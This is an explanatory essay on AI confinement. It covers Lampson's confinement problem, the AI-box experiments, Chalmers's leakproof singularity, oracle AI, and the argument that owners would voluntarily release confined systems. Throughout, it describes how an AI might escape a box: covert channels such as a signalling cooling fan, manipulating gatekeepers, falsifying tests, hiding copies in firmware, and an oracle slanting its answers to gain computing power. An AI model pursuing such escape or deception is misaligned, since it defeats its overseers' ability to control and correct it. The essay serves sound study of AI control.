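# Voluntary release and the limits of AI confinement

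## What confining an AI means and why it appealed

AI confinement, or "boxing", is a proposal for keeping a dangerous artificial intelligence safe by controlling what it can reach. Suppose a laboratory has trained a system that is very good at chemistry and finance, but the staff do not trust it because they cannot tell what it would do if nobody were checking. They could leave it on a machine with no network connection and read its answers off a screen. Or they could give it a web browser to look up papers, access to a company bank account, or control of the robot arm that mixes samples. Each connection makes the system more useful but also gives it another way to do damage.

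Most of the early debate about confinement was about whether a clever enough AI could escape against its keepers' wishes. Another objection is that it would not need to escape, because people would connect it to outside systems themselves. Both objections depend on what confinement is supposed to do, and the idea of confinement is much older than the worry about AI.

### Lampson's problem

The term "confinement" comes from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data that the customer does not want the program's owner to see. Tax software would be a modern example. The customer can complain about wrong outputs if the service does its job badly, but will usually see no sign that it has passed the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement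 problem.

Some of the leaks on his list are crude, such as writing the data into a file that the owner will read later, or storing it until the owner next runs the program. Others are odder, such as encoding a few bits of the data in the amount of the bill that the owner has to receive. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the computer, and a second program running at the same time can read the slowdowns as a signal. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, because the system's designers never meant it to carry information.

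One rule would stop every leak: the confined program makes no calls on any other program. Lampson named this total isolation and thought it quite impractical, since even an innocuous request to the operating system can leak something. His workable version had two main parts:

- If a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined as well. He called this transitivity.
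- The customer, rather than the service, determines everything that goes into channels such as the bill. He called this masking and compared it to a purchase order, where the buyer works out the price from the published rates and the seller can only accept or refuse.

Where blocking a covert channel costs too much, the customer can settle for limiting how much it carries.

Lampson also pointed out that confinement is a constraint someone imposes when a program runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. The same code can be confined one day and unconfined the next because the person running it changed a setting. This applies equally to AI, and much of the later argument about release depends on it.

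### From leaking data to acting on the world

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, adapted the confinement problem from computer security to AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give his definition of the task as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorization. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that humans do. Other writers say "boxing" or "containment", and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treat both words as synonyms for "confinement". In their shared broad sense, a confined AI can affect the outside world only through channels its keepers authorize.

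The word "authorization" presupposes someone who can give it, and it sets no limit on what that person may allow. A system with a browser, a bank account and a robot arm would arguably still meet the letter of the definition if its keepers had approved each one.

Lampson's confined service was a tool of its owner, and it posed no threat unless the owner was waiting for the data. When the confined program is an AI, the worry is about the program itself, which may be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want. Babcock and colleagues expect that an unsafe AGI would probably have reasons to falsify its tests, manipulate the researchers, hide dormant copies of itself in the firmware of devices, and break into computers over the internet. They had no working AGI to observe, so they base this on the theory that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources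 and with nobody able to switch the system off. They add that if the theory is wrong, it may still serve as an upper bound on how hard confinement could be, which seems a fair way to use it.

An ordinary program exploits a covert channel only if its author wrote it to do so, but a capable AI could look for one itself. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send hidden signals in Morse code. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that once the communicating programs can reason strategically, limiting how much information leaks no longer limits the damage.

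The authorized channel is harder to control than the covert ones. Masking worked for the bill because the customer could calculate the right amount independently. Nobody can check an AI's answers this way when its whole value is knowing things its users do not. The answers have to come from the AI, and a person has to read them and decide what to do.

### A sealed machine, a question channel, a simulated world

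The simplest form of confinement is a sealed computer with no network connection, which engineers call an air gap. A commentary on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes a version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which the keepers put the AI in a physical container and let it act on the world only through specific devices. Babcock and colleagues mainly had in mind laboratory tests, where disconnection is possible, but they still thought it insufficient because a system with no network can tamper with the test results, the monitoring software or the hardware it runs on. They recommended several different kinds of barrier, one behind another, and tripwires (monitors that shut the system down if it starts to behave dangerously) beyond an internal boundary that the AI cannot cross.

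A sealed machine whose output nobody may read is useless, so most proposals leave a narrow channel for questions and answers. Yampolskiy ranked the possible levels of communication from unrestricted to none, and recommended an intermediate level that admits only "safe questions". A safe question is one that a human could answer without the help of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual field. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a researcher with two candidate cures for cancer who asks the AI which to pursue first. The researcher could have found the better treatment anyway, so the AI only saves time. Of all the AI proposals, this comes closest to Lampson's masking, because a human could in principle have produced the answer. But allowing only safe questions rules out answers that nobody could reach unaided, which are a large part of why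 anyone would want a superintelligence. That loss matters less where speed alone is very valuable, as it might be in cancer research.

An oracle AI is one that only answers questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy class confinement as an external constraint, imposed by the AI's keepers, and the oracle as an internal one, built in by its designers. An AI built to pursue goals in the world might behave just like an oracle while confined to a box with a text channel, but only because it has no alternative, and it would behave differently outside the box. The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky hoped for an oracle that was "just a calculator", computing what people asked of it and taking no goal-directed actions. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure that anyone could specify such an oracle, because "take no actions" is hard to define and an oracle with the goal of answering accurately might slant its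 answers to obtain more computing power.

The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a role-playing experiment in which one participant plays a boxed AI and the other plays the Gatekeeper, who must talk with the AI and decides whether to release it. The term "gatekeeper" now also means any person or group able to give a confined AI more access. In the laboratory with the chemistry system, that could be an engineer with the administrator's password, a safety committee, or the company that owns the machine, and they may disagree with each other.

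The last of the main forms of confinement puts the AI in a simulated world, where its keepers watch how it behaves before they let it near anything real. The philosopher David Chalmers called the ideal version, from which nothing gets out, a "leakproof singularity". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a related system for evaluating AGI designs inside simulations of the real environment. Other authors considered nesting virtual worlds, so that an AI that broke out of one would find itself in the next, but Sotala and Yampolskiy report that even those authors did not find the approach very promising.

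### The appeal

Confinement appeals mainly because it seems to let people skip the usual alternative, alignment, which is the attempt to give an AI goals that humans would approve of. Nobody knew how to write those goals down. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that they want only things that are easy to supply. They report the view that every moral theory so far would go wrong in some such way if a superintelligence carried it out. If a confined system cannot reach anything, however, its keepers need not know its goals. *Why Isn't AI Containment the Primary AI Safety Strategy*, a post by an advocate on the forum LessWrong, calls containment "a more intuitive and less complex approach" than alignment.

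A second attraction is that a developer can confine a system after building it. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this most valuable for a team that reached AGI unexpectedly. Such a team might have spent little on security, but its system might also be limited enough for simple confinement to hold. They suggested that somebody develop cheap, easy-to-use, off-the-shelf confinement software for these teams. But they cautioned that confinement added afterwards is much less reliable than confinement planned from the start, and that a team running an elementary version might believe it had done its duty.

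Confinement also gives researchers time to study an AI. Babcock and colleagues doubted, based on experience with ordinary software, that developers would get a safe design right on the first try. They wanted a container in which researchers could test and repair an AGI while working on two properties that would provide more lasting safety. With value learning, the AI learns what humans value and furthers it. With corrigibility, it helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist. A system with both would not need a container. Yampolskiy similarly hoped that a more secure box might delay harm from a superintelligence while humanity still drew some benefit from it.

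The researchers who did the most to develop confinement claimed less for it than the LessWrong advocate does. Babcock and colleagues say it is not a long-term solution. Sotala and Yampolskiy call it a first line of defence and think relying on it alone is risky. A box used as a substitute for alignment has to stay shut for as long as the AI exists, whereas a plan that uses the box as a stage in testing includes a point when somebody looks at the results and decides to open it.

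### Internet, money and actuators

"Opening the box" can mean granting an AI any of several kinds of access, and a gatekeeper can grant one without the others. Three kinds matter most.

Internet access lets a system read, send messages and run software on other machines. A misaligned system would use the same access to copy itself elsewhere or break into other computers.

Money lets a system buy computing power, trade, and pay people to do what it cannot do itself. High-frequency trading programs were already a limited example of this when Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote. They bought and sold within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each decision.

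Actuators are devices that let software act physically, such as robots, vehicles and laboratory equipment. According to the IEET commentary, an AI with the right set of actuators could conceivably perform any sort of action.

The kinds are less separate in practice than in theory. A system with a browser and a payment card can order an experiment from a firm that owns robots, and so use actuators that its own laboratory never connected. Lampson's transitivity applies again here, because confinement fails once an AI can call on anything that is not also confined.

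### Two conditions

Confinement rests on two conditions. The barrier must hold, and the people who control it must want it to hold.

The first condition covers the gatekeeper's judgement as well as the hardware. An AI has escaped if it gains access that its keepers meant to deny it, whether through a technical weakness or by manipulating them. The second condition can fail even when the barrier works. In voluntary release, somebody entitled or able to open the box knowingly gives the AI access because they expect to gain from it. Most cases are clearly either escape or voluntary release, but some will not be, because an AI that truthfully describes what it could do with an internet connection also gives its gatekeeper a reason to supply one.

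## The debate over whether a confined AI could escape

Most early writers on confinement assumed that the keepers would want the AI to stay confined, and asked whether a machine much cleverer than its keepers could escape anyway. They only occasionally considered that the keepers might release it for their own reasons. In 2018, two commenters on LessWrong argued about whether the specialists had noticed this problem at all.

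### Vinge's locked house

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine such machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

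At that ratio, a year inside the house lasts about 32 seconds outside. The prisoner can prepare each message for as long as it likes, but in ten years of its time the masters can read for only about five minutes. The masters can also take their time. If they spend a week checking a piece of advice, some 19,000 years pass in the house and the prisoner is still locked in. Patient masters are defeated by advice they want to use and cannot check, which is the difficulty with any oracle's answers, and not by the difference in speed.

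If the masters follow the advice without realizing that it unlocks the door, they don't intend to free anyone, so this is an escape, though it works only because they wanted the advice. In the LessWrong post *satchlj's shortform*, satchlj quotes the passage and wonders whether later writers have had any really new insights into the broad problem.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky was more interested in whether the keeper would hold firm than in how fast the machine was. According to his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, the AI-box experiment began when yet another person asked him why not just build an AI and keep it isolated in the computer. He gave the usual answer, that humans are not secure systems and a superintelligence would persuade somebody to let it out. The other person could not imagine anything an AI could say to change a firm decision made in advance. So Yudkowsky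 offered to play the AI over a private text chat, and to pay $10 if he was still in the box at the end.

He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean, for $20, that July. Both let him out. The players had agreed on only two rules beforehand, a minimum of two hours and secrecy about what they said. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second game. He says that he had kept to the AI's half of it in both games, and that he wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half. The main rules are these:

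- The AI player may argue in any way, honest or not, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. Real money is ruled out.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper "really, voluntarily" lets it out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. Nor does getting the gatekeeper to accept something that a real AI could use to get loose.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or for none, and may drop out of character.
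- There is one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the right to release the AI and cannot consult a committee or friends.
- If the gatekeeper tests the AI or one of its inventions, the AI player decides what the test finds.

Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, bringing his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

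Yudkowsky has never published a transcript. In an email of 9 July 2002, he explained that he did not want people to read one and say that they would not have been convinced. He argued that advocates of boxing would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper. This is a fair point about how people read transcripts, but the secrecy also means that only the players know what persuaded the gatekeeper.

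### What five games can show

The disputed claim was that no words at all could change a determined gatekeeper's mind. If the players are telling the truth, one counterexample is enough to refute such a strong claim, at least for that gatekeeper, so the small sample does not matter much on this point.

Yudkowsky's five games are weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if they were a random sample, three wins would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%, at 95% confidence. They were not a random sample, because Yudkowsky played the AI every time and his opponents differed. The first two had said that they could not imagine losing, while the later ones seemed to him merely curious. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

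Other people have played since. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports another release under much the same rules. Such reports show that the result does not depend on Yudkowsky personally, but they don't help estimate how often Gatekeepers release the AI, because a Gatekeeper who lost a strange and upsetting game is probably more likely to write about it than one who refused for two hours.

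The game also differs from a real case in ways that could make release more or less likely. A gatekeeper who knows that nobody will get hurt has less reason to hold out. But the AI player is human, and a real superintelligence would presumably be better at persuading the gatekeeper. A real laboratory could also require several people to agree before releasing the AI. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers, but said he didn't have the time to do it himself.

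The rule against real-world stakes matters most for the question of voluntary release. Under this rule, the gatekeeper gains nothing by opening the box and a small sum by keeping it shut, whereas a company could earn a fortune by connecting its AI to the internet. The rule makes sense because Yudkowsky wanted to test whether words alone could persuade the gatekeeper to open the box, but it removes the motive that makes voluntary release likely.

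His use of "voluntarily" can mislead here. In the rules, it means that the gatekeeper knew what he was typing. But the gatekeeper had resolved to refuse, so the AI player had to change his mind, and the rules allowed the AI player to "attempt to take over the Gatekeeper party's mind". Without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI player manipulated the gatekeeper, which would make it an escape, or gave him a good reason, which would make it look more like voluntary release.

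### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to give the pessimism about boxes a more careful argument. He began from a precaution. Even if designers believe they have built a benign AI, they will want to verify this before giving it free access to the world. Hence the simulated world of his "leakproof singularity", whose laws would be such that no action taken inside could cause a leak. He then argued that nobody could achieve this ideal:

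1. A confined system is of no use or interest unless it affects people in some way. At a minimum somebody has to observe it, and observing it already lets information out. A truly leakproof system is therefore impossible "or at least pointless".
2. Whether the system itself gets out is up to its creators. They will presumably have some way of giving it more access, and many of the benefits may lie in doing so.
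3. A superintelligence that can talk to its creators can work out from human psychology which messages would make them grant that access.
4. It does not even have to talk to them. If it has read human texts it can model the people watching it, and behave in a way that leads them to let it out.
5. The creators must therefore keep information about themselves from getting in, as well as keeping the system from getting out. They cannot fully do this, since they designed the simulated world and its design holds clues about them.

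He concluded that if a superintelligence wants to escape, "it almost certainly will".

The first step shows only that someone watching a screen receives information, which alone gives the system no power over anything. The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth steps, which contain a gap. A system that knew a person's psychology perfectly could find a message that persuades them, if one exists, but there may not be one for every gatekeeper, and it may not fit through a narrow channel. Yudkowsky replies in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that people who cannot think of a convincing argument have only failed to find one so far. That is a good reason to distrust one's own confidence, but it doesn't prove that the argument exists. Chalmers calls the superintelligence's task "straightforward" without saying much more. Still, by superintelligence he means something at least as far beyond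 the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, and it would be rash to rely on a gatekeeper to resist such a system.

The conclusion applies only to a superintelligence that wants to get out. Chalmers was more hopeful about earlier and weaker systems. He thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could observe them without giving them control over the world, if the designers left no exits in the simulation and did not communicate with the systems inside. He admitted that simulating a whole world would take enormous computing power and slow the AI down, though he did not think slowness was necessarily bad. If the systems had undesirable properties, their creators could leave them in isolation and run the simulation more slowly. He was reluctant to have it switched off, because that would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious. If the systems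 looked safe and helpful, the creators could remove the barriers in stages.

His advice to "minimize input" by keeping knowledge about humans away from the AI is poorly suited to today's language models, which developers train on vast amounts of human writing. A language model would already have the knowledge that the fourth step requires before its makers confined it.

### Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on oracles

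Two years later, the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined methods for controlling an oracle AI in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). People sometimes cite the paper as a case against boxing, and it does call examining these methods a "generally discouraging" exercise. The researchers thought developers should always use physical controls, but that these were not enough to make an oracle safe. They found the other methods insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. They also warned against naively relying on a virtual world to hold the oracle, an approach close to what Chalmers had recommended for early systems. Motivational control, which shapes what the AI wants, seemed potentially promising to them, but they thought people would need to understand AI motivation better before using it.

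They did not conclude that anyone should give up. Control methods in other fields had been through long theoretical study or practical refinement, while this field had barely started, so they expected a little effort to bring a lot of progress. They also thought an oracle was safer than a general AI with free access to the world. They argued that keeping an oracle contained and its answers accurate is a strictly simpler problem than making a free AI safe. Confinement also lets people limit what the AI can touch and what it knows, and makes many of the motivational methods work better. They concluded that the creation of superhuman AI "may turn out to be potentially survivable".

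This seems right as a comparison between two machines run by the same careful team, but it tells us less about what happens when teams compete. The paper's third section warns that competition rewards those who skimp on precautions. Keeping an oracle in a box is one such precaution, and it presumably puts a team at a disadvantage.

### Whether the specialists had overlooked voluntary release

The 2018 exchange took place under *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post about existential risk from AI. Kaj Sotala, who had written the 2015 survey with Yampolskiy, objected to the post's advice to "focus on technical solutions to x-risk rather than political or societal". He said that people who think only about technical problems may not notice when a social problem makes their solution unworkable. His example was oracle AI. Researchers had worked on how to keep an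 AI in its box or make it want to stay there, but he said all of that is useless "if there are others who have reasons to let their AI out of ...".

Another commenter replied that anyone who had made a useful contribution on oracles already knew that letting several organizations hold one for a significant time would end the world. The commenter said these people were instead studying whether somebody who had the only oracle for six months could use it to save the world.

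Sotala answered that the papers did not say so. He named four: one by Chalmers, one by Yampolskiy, one by Armstrong and his co-authors, and one by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy. As far as he could find, none mentioned the danger of several organizations having oracles. They discussed only whether containment was feasible, which left the impression that successful containment would be enough. As evidence, he quoted the conclusion of the Armstrong paper at length.

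Sotala is right that Chalmers's section on confinement doesn't consider several organizations. Chalmers writes throughout about what "we" should do, as if one group of creators would observe the AI and decide, and he never asks what happens if another group decides differently. But he doesn't discuss only feasibility. He says that the creators could choose to connect the AI and might have good reasons to, though he treats this as something a clever AI could exploit, not as a danger in its own right.

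The Armstrong paper is similar. It is not purely technical either, because its warning about competition concerns what developers will choose to do. But the conclusion that Sotala quoted does not repeat the warning, and a reader who saw only that conclusion could easily think that better control methods would solve the problem. The other two papers on his list are by researchers who have elsewhere treated a box as a way to gain time rather than a lasting solution. That view does not address the case of several organizations, but it does not suggest that a good box would be enough.

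The other commenter's claim is much harder to test. When Sotala pointed to the papers, the commenter restated it as a claim about what researchers believed. According to the commenter, everyone who had made useful advances on oracle safety, including Armstrong but not Yampolskiy, saw a safe oracle as a way to gain a decisive strategic advantage quickly and use it to get to a good future. A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. The commenter added that nobody could have published this in a serious academic journal in the 2010s, and that one would have to look for it in blogs and private correspondence. Researchers also had a reason to keep quiet, because the plan sounds too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

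That may well be true, and it is consistent with the Armstrong paper's warning about competition, but it explains the lack of evidence without supplying any. The commenter asked for counterexamples but did not produce a blog post or a letter in support. The word "useful" also makes the claim hard to refute, since the commenter could dismiss a researcher who disagreed, as with Yampolskiy. Sotala conceded more than he needed to. He accepted that the commenter was in a better position to know what researchers thought, and said that the insufficiency of confinement was "rather obvious if you think about it at all".

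Even if the commenter was right about what researchers believed, the commenter concedes most of Sotala's point in the six-month defence. If it would be a catastrophe for several organizations to have working oracles, then a working box is not enough. The commenter never said why, though. The owners might release their oracles, but they might also misuse the answers or lose control of the machines, so the commenter did not quite endorse the argument from voluntary release.

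The defence also requires the single owner to build an oracle first, keep everyone else from catching up, and leave its own oracle unconnected for six months while using the answers to become more powerful than anybody else. Sotala had objected to such plans in his opening comment. He argued that an organization that means to be first has to race, which leaves it no time to make the AI safe, and that trying to prevent the race brings back a social problem. He credited Seth Baum, another writer on AI risk, with the general point that a safe design does no good unless developers choose to use it.

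### Whether confinement was ever the main plan

The record mostly suggests that specialists never relied on confinement, so it matters less that their papers left out the owners' motives. Chalmers summed up his advice in seven maxims, and put brain emulation, human-friendly values and a slow pace ahead of anything to do with virtual worlds. Sotala and Yampolskiy called confinement a first line of defence. The post that started the 2018 exchange urges readers to solve alignment and does not recommend confinement. Even the LessWrong advocate of containment assumed in the title that containment was not the primary strategy.

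The people who suggested boxing as a complete answer seem mostly to have been newcomers. Yudkowsky's "Nth" person is one example. Sotala recalled that in almost every informal discussion he had seen, somebody unfamiliar with the field would suggest boxing, and somebody else would answer that you can't box an AI that is smarter than you. The conversation would then drift to whether intelligence is magic and how far to trust the AI-box experiments. This is one person's memory, but it fits Yudkowsky's account of how the experiments began.

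Specialists rarely treated confinement as the whole plan, but some serious plans depended on it and so needed an owner who would keep the box shut. Drexler was not a newcomer, and Vinge thought his proposal worth answering. In 2002 Yudkowsky would play only against people who were "actually advocating" an AI box as part of their strategy, so he must have expected to find some. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw reasons to steer research on highly intelligent AI towards the oracle model, which needs a box, among other things.

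Sotala could recall only his own papers discussing in any detail why an owner might not keep an AI confined. The 2015 survey says that many factors would tempt the owners of an oracle to turn it into an agent that acts on its own. A commenter reproduced the passage under the LessWrong post *But how likely are we to create a dangerous paperclipper*. In 2018 Sotala was frustrated that popular discussions still treated "you can't box a superintelligence" as the main argument against oracles. He thought the owners' own reasons for opening the box were a much more compelling argument.

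## The argument that people would release it themselves

Suppose that somebody completely solves the technical side of confinement. Nothing leaks through the cooling fan, and no AI can manipulate its gatekeeper. Sotala's objection would still stand, because it is about what the owners want. He did not set it out as a formal argument, but his writings contain all the parts of one:

1. Much of an AI's value lies in the access that confinement denies it.
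2. The AI's owners or users can grant that access.
3. Several actors will hold such systems.
4. At least one of them will have a motive to grant the access.
5. One dangerous release can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion is that a perfect barrier would not by itself bring safety.

This argument assumes less about the AI than Chalmers's did. The AI doesn't have to be a superintelligence, understand human psychology, or even want to get out. But the argument assumes more about people. Someone with a motive to open the box may have stronger reasons to keep it shut, so premise 4 doesn't establish that anyone would release the AI, let alone that the release would be dangerous. Premises 3 and 5 also depend on how many owners there are and how much harm one system could do, which are separate questions from why any owner would open a box.

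The words "by itself" leave open the possibility that a good barrier would bring safety if laws or agreements made everyone use it.

### What an owner gives up

Chalmers mentioned the first premise without arguing for it. He wrote that many of the benefits might lie in access to things like the internet and "physical effectors" (actuators).

A LessWrong commenter replied more bluntly to his paper in April 2010. The commenter expected developers to use test harnesses, but thought that nobody would keep the machines permanently restrained out of "sheer paranoia", since that "would stop us from using them". The commenter argued that people want machine intelligence to help them reach their goals, and a machine shut in a virtual world cannot do that. This was probably the user timtyler, who made the same complaint in the discussion under lukeprog's *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the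 Singularity* (2012).

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that an AGI that acts freely could serve its creators better than a constrained one, which makes it less likely that everybody will adopt safety constraints. A more recent version of the argument appears in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page calls an AI that cannot affect the world "safe but useless" and argues that people lose the safety once they let the AI affect the world in order to use it.

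"Useless" seems too strong, because answers alone can be very valuable. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay that opposes building full AGI and superintelligence, predicts "huge utility" from passive oracles and narrow systems. If a sealed machine prints the structure of a new antibiotic, chemists can make it, test it on bacteria and run trials without giving the machine control of any lab equipment. A mathematical proof is even easier to use safely, since people or simple programs can check each line. In cases like these, the owner gets most of the value from the answer and has little reason to connect the machine to the outside world.

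An AI that only answers questions is a poor substitute for one that can act when the value depends on speed. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected financial firms to adopt most advances toward AGI quickly, with little opportunity for a person to vet each trade. A trading oracle that waited for approval would lose to a rival's program that traded without it. Some missile defence systems already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

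The same problem arises in slower work when there are many steps. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser. Suppose an agent needs ten seconds for each step, and a person needs two minutes to check it. A task of 200 steps then takes about 33 minutes without approvals and more than seven hours with them. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a user who has approved the first fifty steps without finding a mistake might stop checking. That would be delegation, which means handing over a task along with the power to carry it out without approval of each step.

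Direct access can also matter because a link to a human is expensive or fragile. In later work, Sotala cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow's analysis of why governments would want autonomous weapons. Remotely piloted drones need a lot of bandwidth, which limits how many can fly at once, and they depend on satellites that an enemy can jam or attack. An underwater drone may have to keep working after it loses all contact. Air combat already strains the human nervous system, while routine drone flights are so dull that boredom contributes to accidents. Crews are also expensive to train and pay. A better oracle would not solve these problems, because they all come from keeping a person in control.

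The most valuable answers can also be hard to use without weakening the confinement. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* imagines Alice, who helps an AI build things that no human could build alone. She has to perform many actions that she doesn't fully understand, so she in effect becomes the AI's arms and legs. The antibiotic example avoids this problem because the chemists can test the drug without knowing how the AI found it. Without such a test, the owner can get the value of an answer only by giving up much of the protection that confinement provides. In the extreme case, a confined AI that only gives advice might in practice be in charge.

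So premise 1 is true of only some uses. It is weakest for research whose results people can check without time pressure, and strongest where opponents act fast or a task has too many steps to supervise. The argument does not require premise 1 to hold for every use, because an owner who would keep a drug-discovery system sealed may still connect a trading system built on the same model.

### Who holds the key

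The second premise is easier to defend, because the creators of a confined AI have good reason to build a box that can be opened. If they want to test the AI before letting it out, a box that nobody could open would defeat the purpose. They could split the key between several people so that no single engineer could open the box, but the group still could.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that people could turn any oracle into a free-acting AGI relatively easily. One way is to write a short program that asks the oracle what to do next, carries out the answer on a computer, and sends back the result with the next question. The combined system can then act, even though the oracle still only answers questions. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave the example of Auto-GPT, a program that turned a language model into an agent in this way. The conversion may work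 badly if the oracle is poor at planning, and a user who can access a model only through a company's service can do less with it than the company can. Still, someone other than the oracle's builder could write such a program.

Giving an AI money is harder than giving it a network connection, because banks ask who owns an account. Legal scholars have described ways around this. Sotala, citing work by Shawn Bayern, reports that under American law a person can register a limited liability company, sign an operating agreement that puts an AI in charge, and then withdraw, leaving a legal entity that no human controls. Where the law forbids companies without owners, several companies can own each other. The entity could then rent property, open accounts, sue people who break contracts and order goods online. This argument addresses what the statutes permit, not whether anybody would trust such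 a company with anything important.

Some people would let AIs hold money and other resources in order to make them easier to govern. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes "A-corps", registered entities through which AIs could hold computing power and capital and act on their own. The reasoning is that AI agents need resources whatever their goals are, and that a court can seize resources held in a registered name but can do little to anonymous copies of an AI. The proposal would give AIs resources and independence that strict confinement would withhold.

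### From tempted owners to a list of motives

The case for premise 4 grew over several years. In the 2015 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy presented it as an objection to one safety proposal, under the heading "Oracles are likely to be released". They described trading and weapons, and expected autonomous systems to become increasingly dominant in any broad field with high stakes, opponents and a need to act quickly. People whose opponents hand control to their machines may have little choice but to do the same. Sotala and Yampolskiy added briefly that somebody close to death might free an AI, and that some designers might prefer on moral or aesthetic grounds to give advanced minds more freedom.

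Their evidence was about narrow systems, which could lose a fortune or shoot down the wrong aircraft but could not threaten humanity. It shows that organizations give up control when acting faster benefits them. It is weaker evidence of what organizations would do with a system they thought might kill everybody. The "likely" in their heading seems to rest more on judgement than on any estimate. They still considered oracles safer than free agents, as long as people kept them as pure oracles, and a possible stepping stone to safe agents.

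In his 2016 blog post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala considered how an AI could gain the power to act autonomously. He treated voluntary release as a separate route, alongside escape and the case where the AI stays confined but ends up in control. He argued, as he did again in the 2018 exchange, that one group's working box may be of limited benefit if another group frees its own AI. He also gave a motive for release that the section on oracles had not listed, confidence that the AI is safe. He concluded that ways of confining AIs would not be sufficient "even if we knew that those ways worked".

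The fullest version is in his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, published in 2018 in a book dated 2019. A Polish magazine published a translation in 2024 as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*. The chapter separates the technical challenge of confinement from the social one and adds crime and terrorism to the list of motives, bringing the total to five. His own summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, splits the confidence motive into confidence that the AI lacks dangerous capabilities and confidence that it has good values.

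### The motives

The best-supported motive is profit, or the fear of losing to a rival that has already given an AI more control. Sotala expected established companies to hesitate, because a malfunction could ruin them, and startups to go first. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch, but other firms kept trading by algorithm. Sotala feared that companies would keep reducing human control to compete with each other, much as governments compete by cutting taxes. A founder could also start many AI-run companies with a little capital each, and lose only that capital if they failed. Knight Capital bore its own loss, but the owner of a catastrophically dangerous AI would keep the profits while everybody shared the risk. Ordinary commercial caution would therefore protect the public less than it protects shareholders.

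Criminals might release an AI to avoid blame for its crimes. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities*, argues that legal entities without human controllers would prosper "first and most" in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over entities that people run. Sotala explains that somebody might tell an AI simply to maximize profit. If the AI then decides by itself to commit a crime, prosecutors might be able to charge the person with recklessness at most. A terrorist who plans an attack also risks his life, whereas an AI-run entity risks only its budget. Most terrorist groups would not want to destroy the world, but Sotala notes that some religious and ecological extremists might.

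Other people might release an AI because they believe it is wrong to imprison one. Sotala cites the philosopher David Gunkel, who has raised the question of moral rights for machines. Sotala adds that a designer might come to see an AI as something like a child that deserves to act for itself, even if the designer knew that it couldn't suffer. He offers less evidence for this motive than for any other. A philosopher who opposes confinement also doesn't control a confined AI, so the few people who do would have to share the belief.

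Sotala and Yampolskiy took the case of desperation from *Singularity rising* (2012), by the economist James Miller. An owner might have a 2% chance of surviving an illness and think that a released AI would have a 10% chance of saving him and would otherwise kill everyone. Release would raise his chances fivefold, so he would choose it if he cared only about his own survival, but not if he gave much weight to other people's deaths. The leaders of a country that is losing a war could reason the same way. But the owner might first ask the confined AI for a cure, so his reason to release it depends on premise 1. He must need the AI to do something that its answers cannot do, or cannot do in time.

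### Why confidence matters most

In each of the other cases, somebody knows about a danger and accepts it, or doesn't care to find out. That gives others grounds to intervene. Governments can punish reckless companies, police can watch terrorists, and a laboratory can keep a dying founder away from the controls. But these measures do little against a team that sincerely believes its AI is harmless. Such a team could cause a disaster by mistake without being reckless, and it would think that a law against releasing dangerous AIs did not apply to it.

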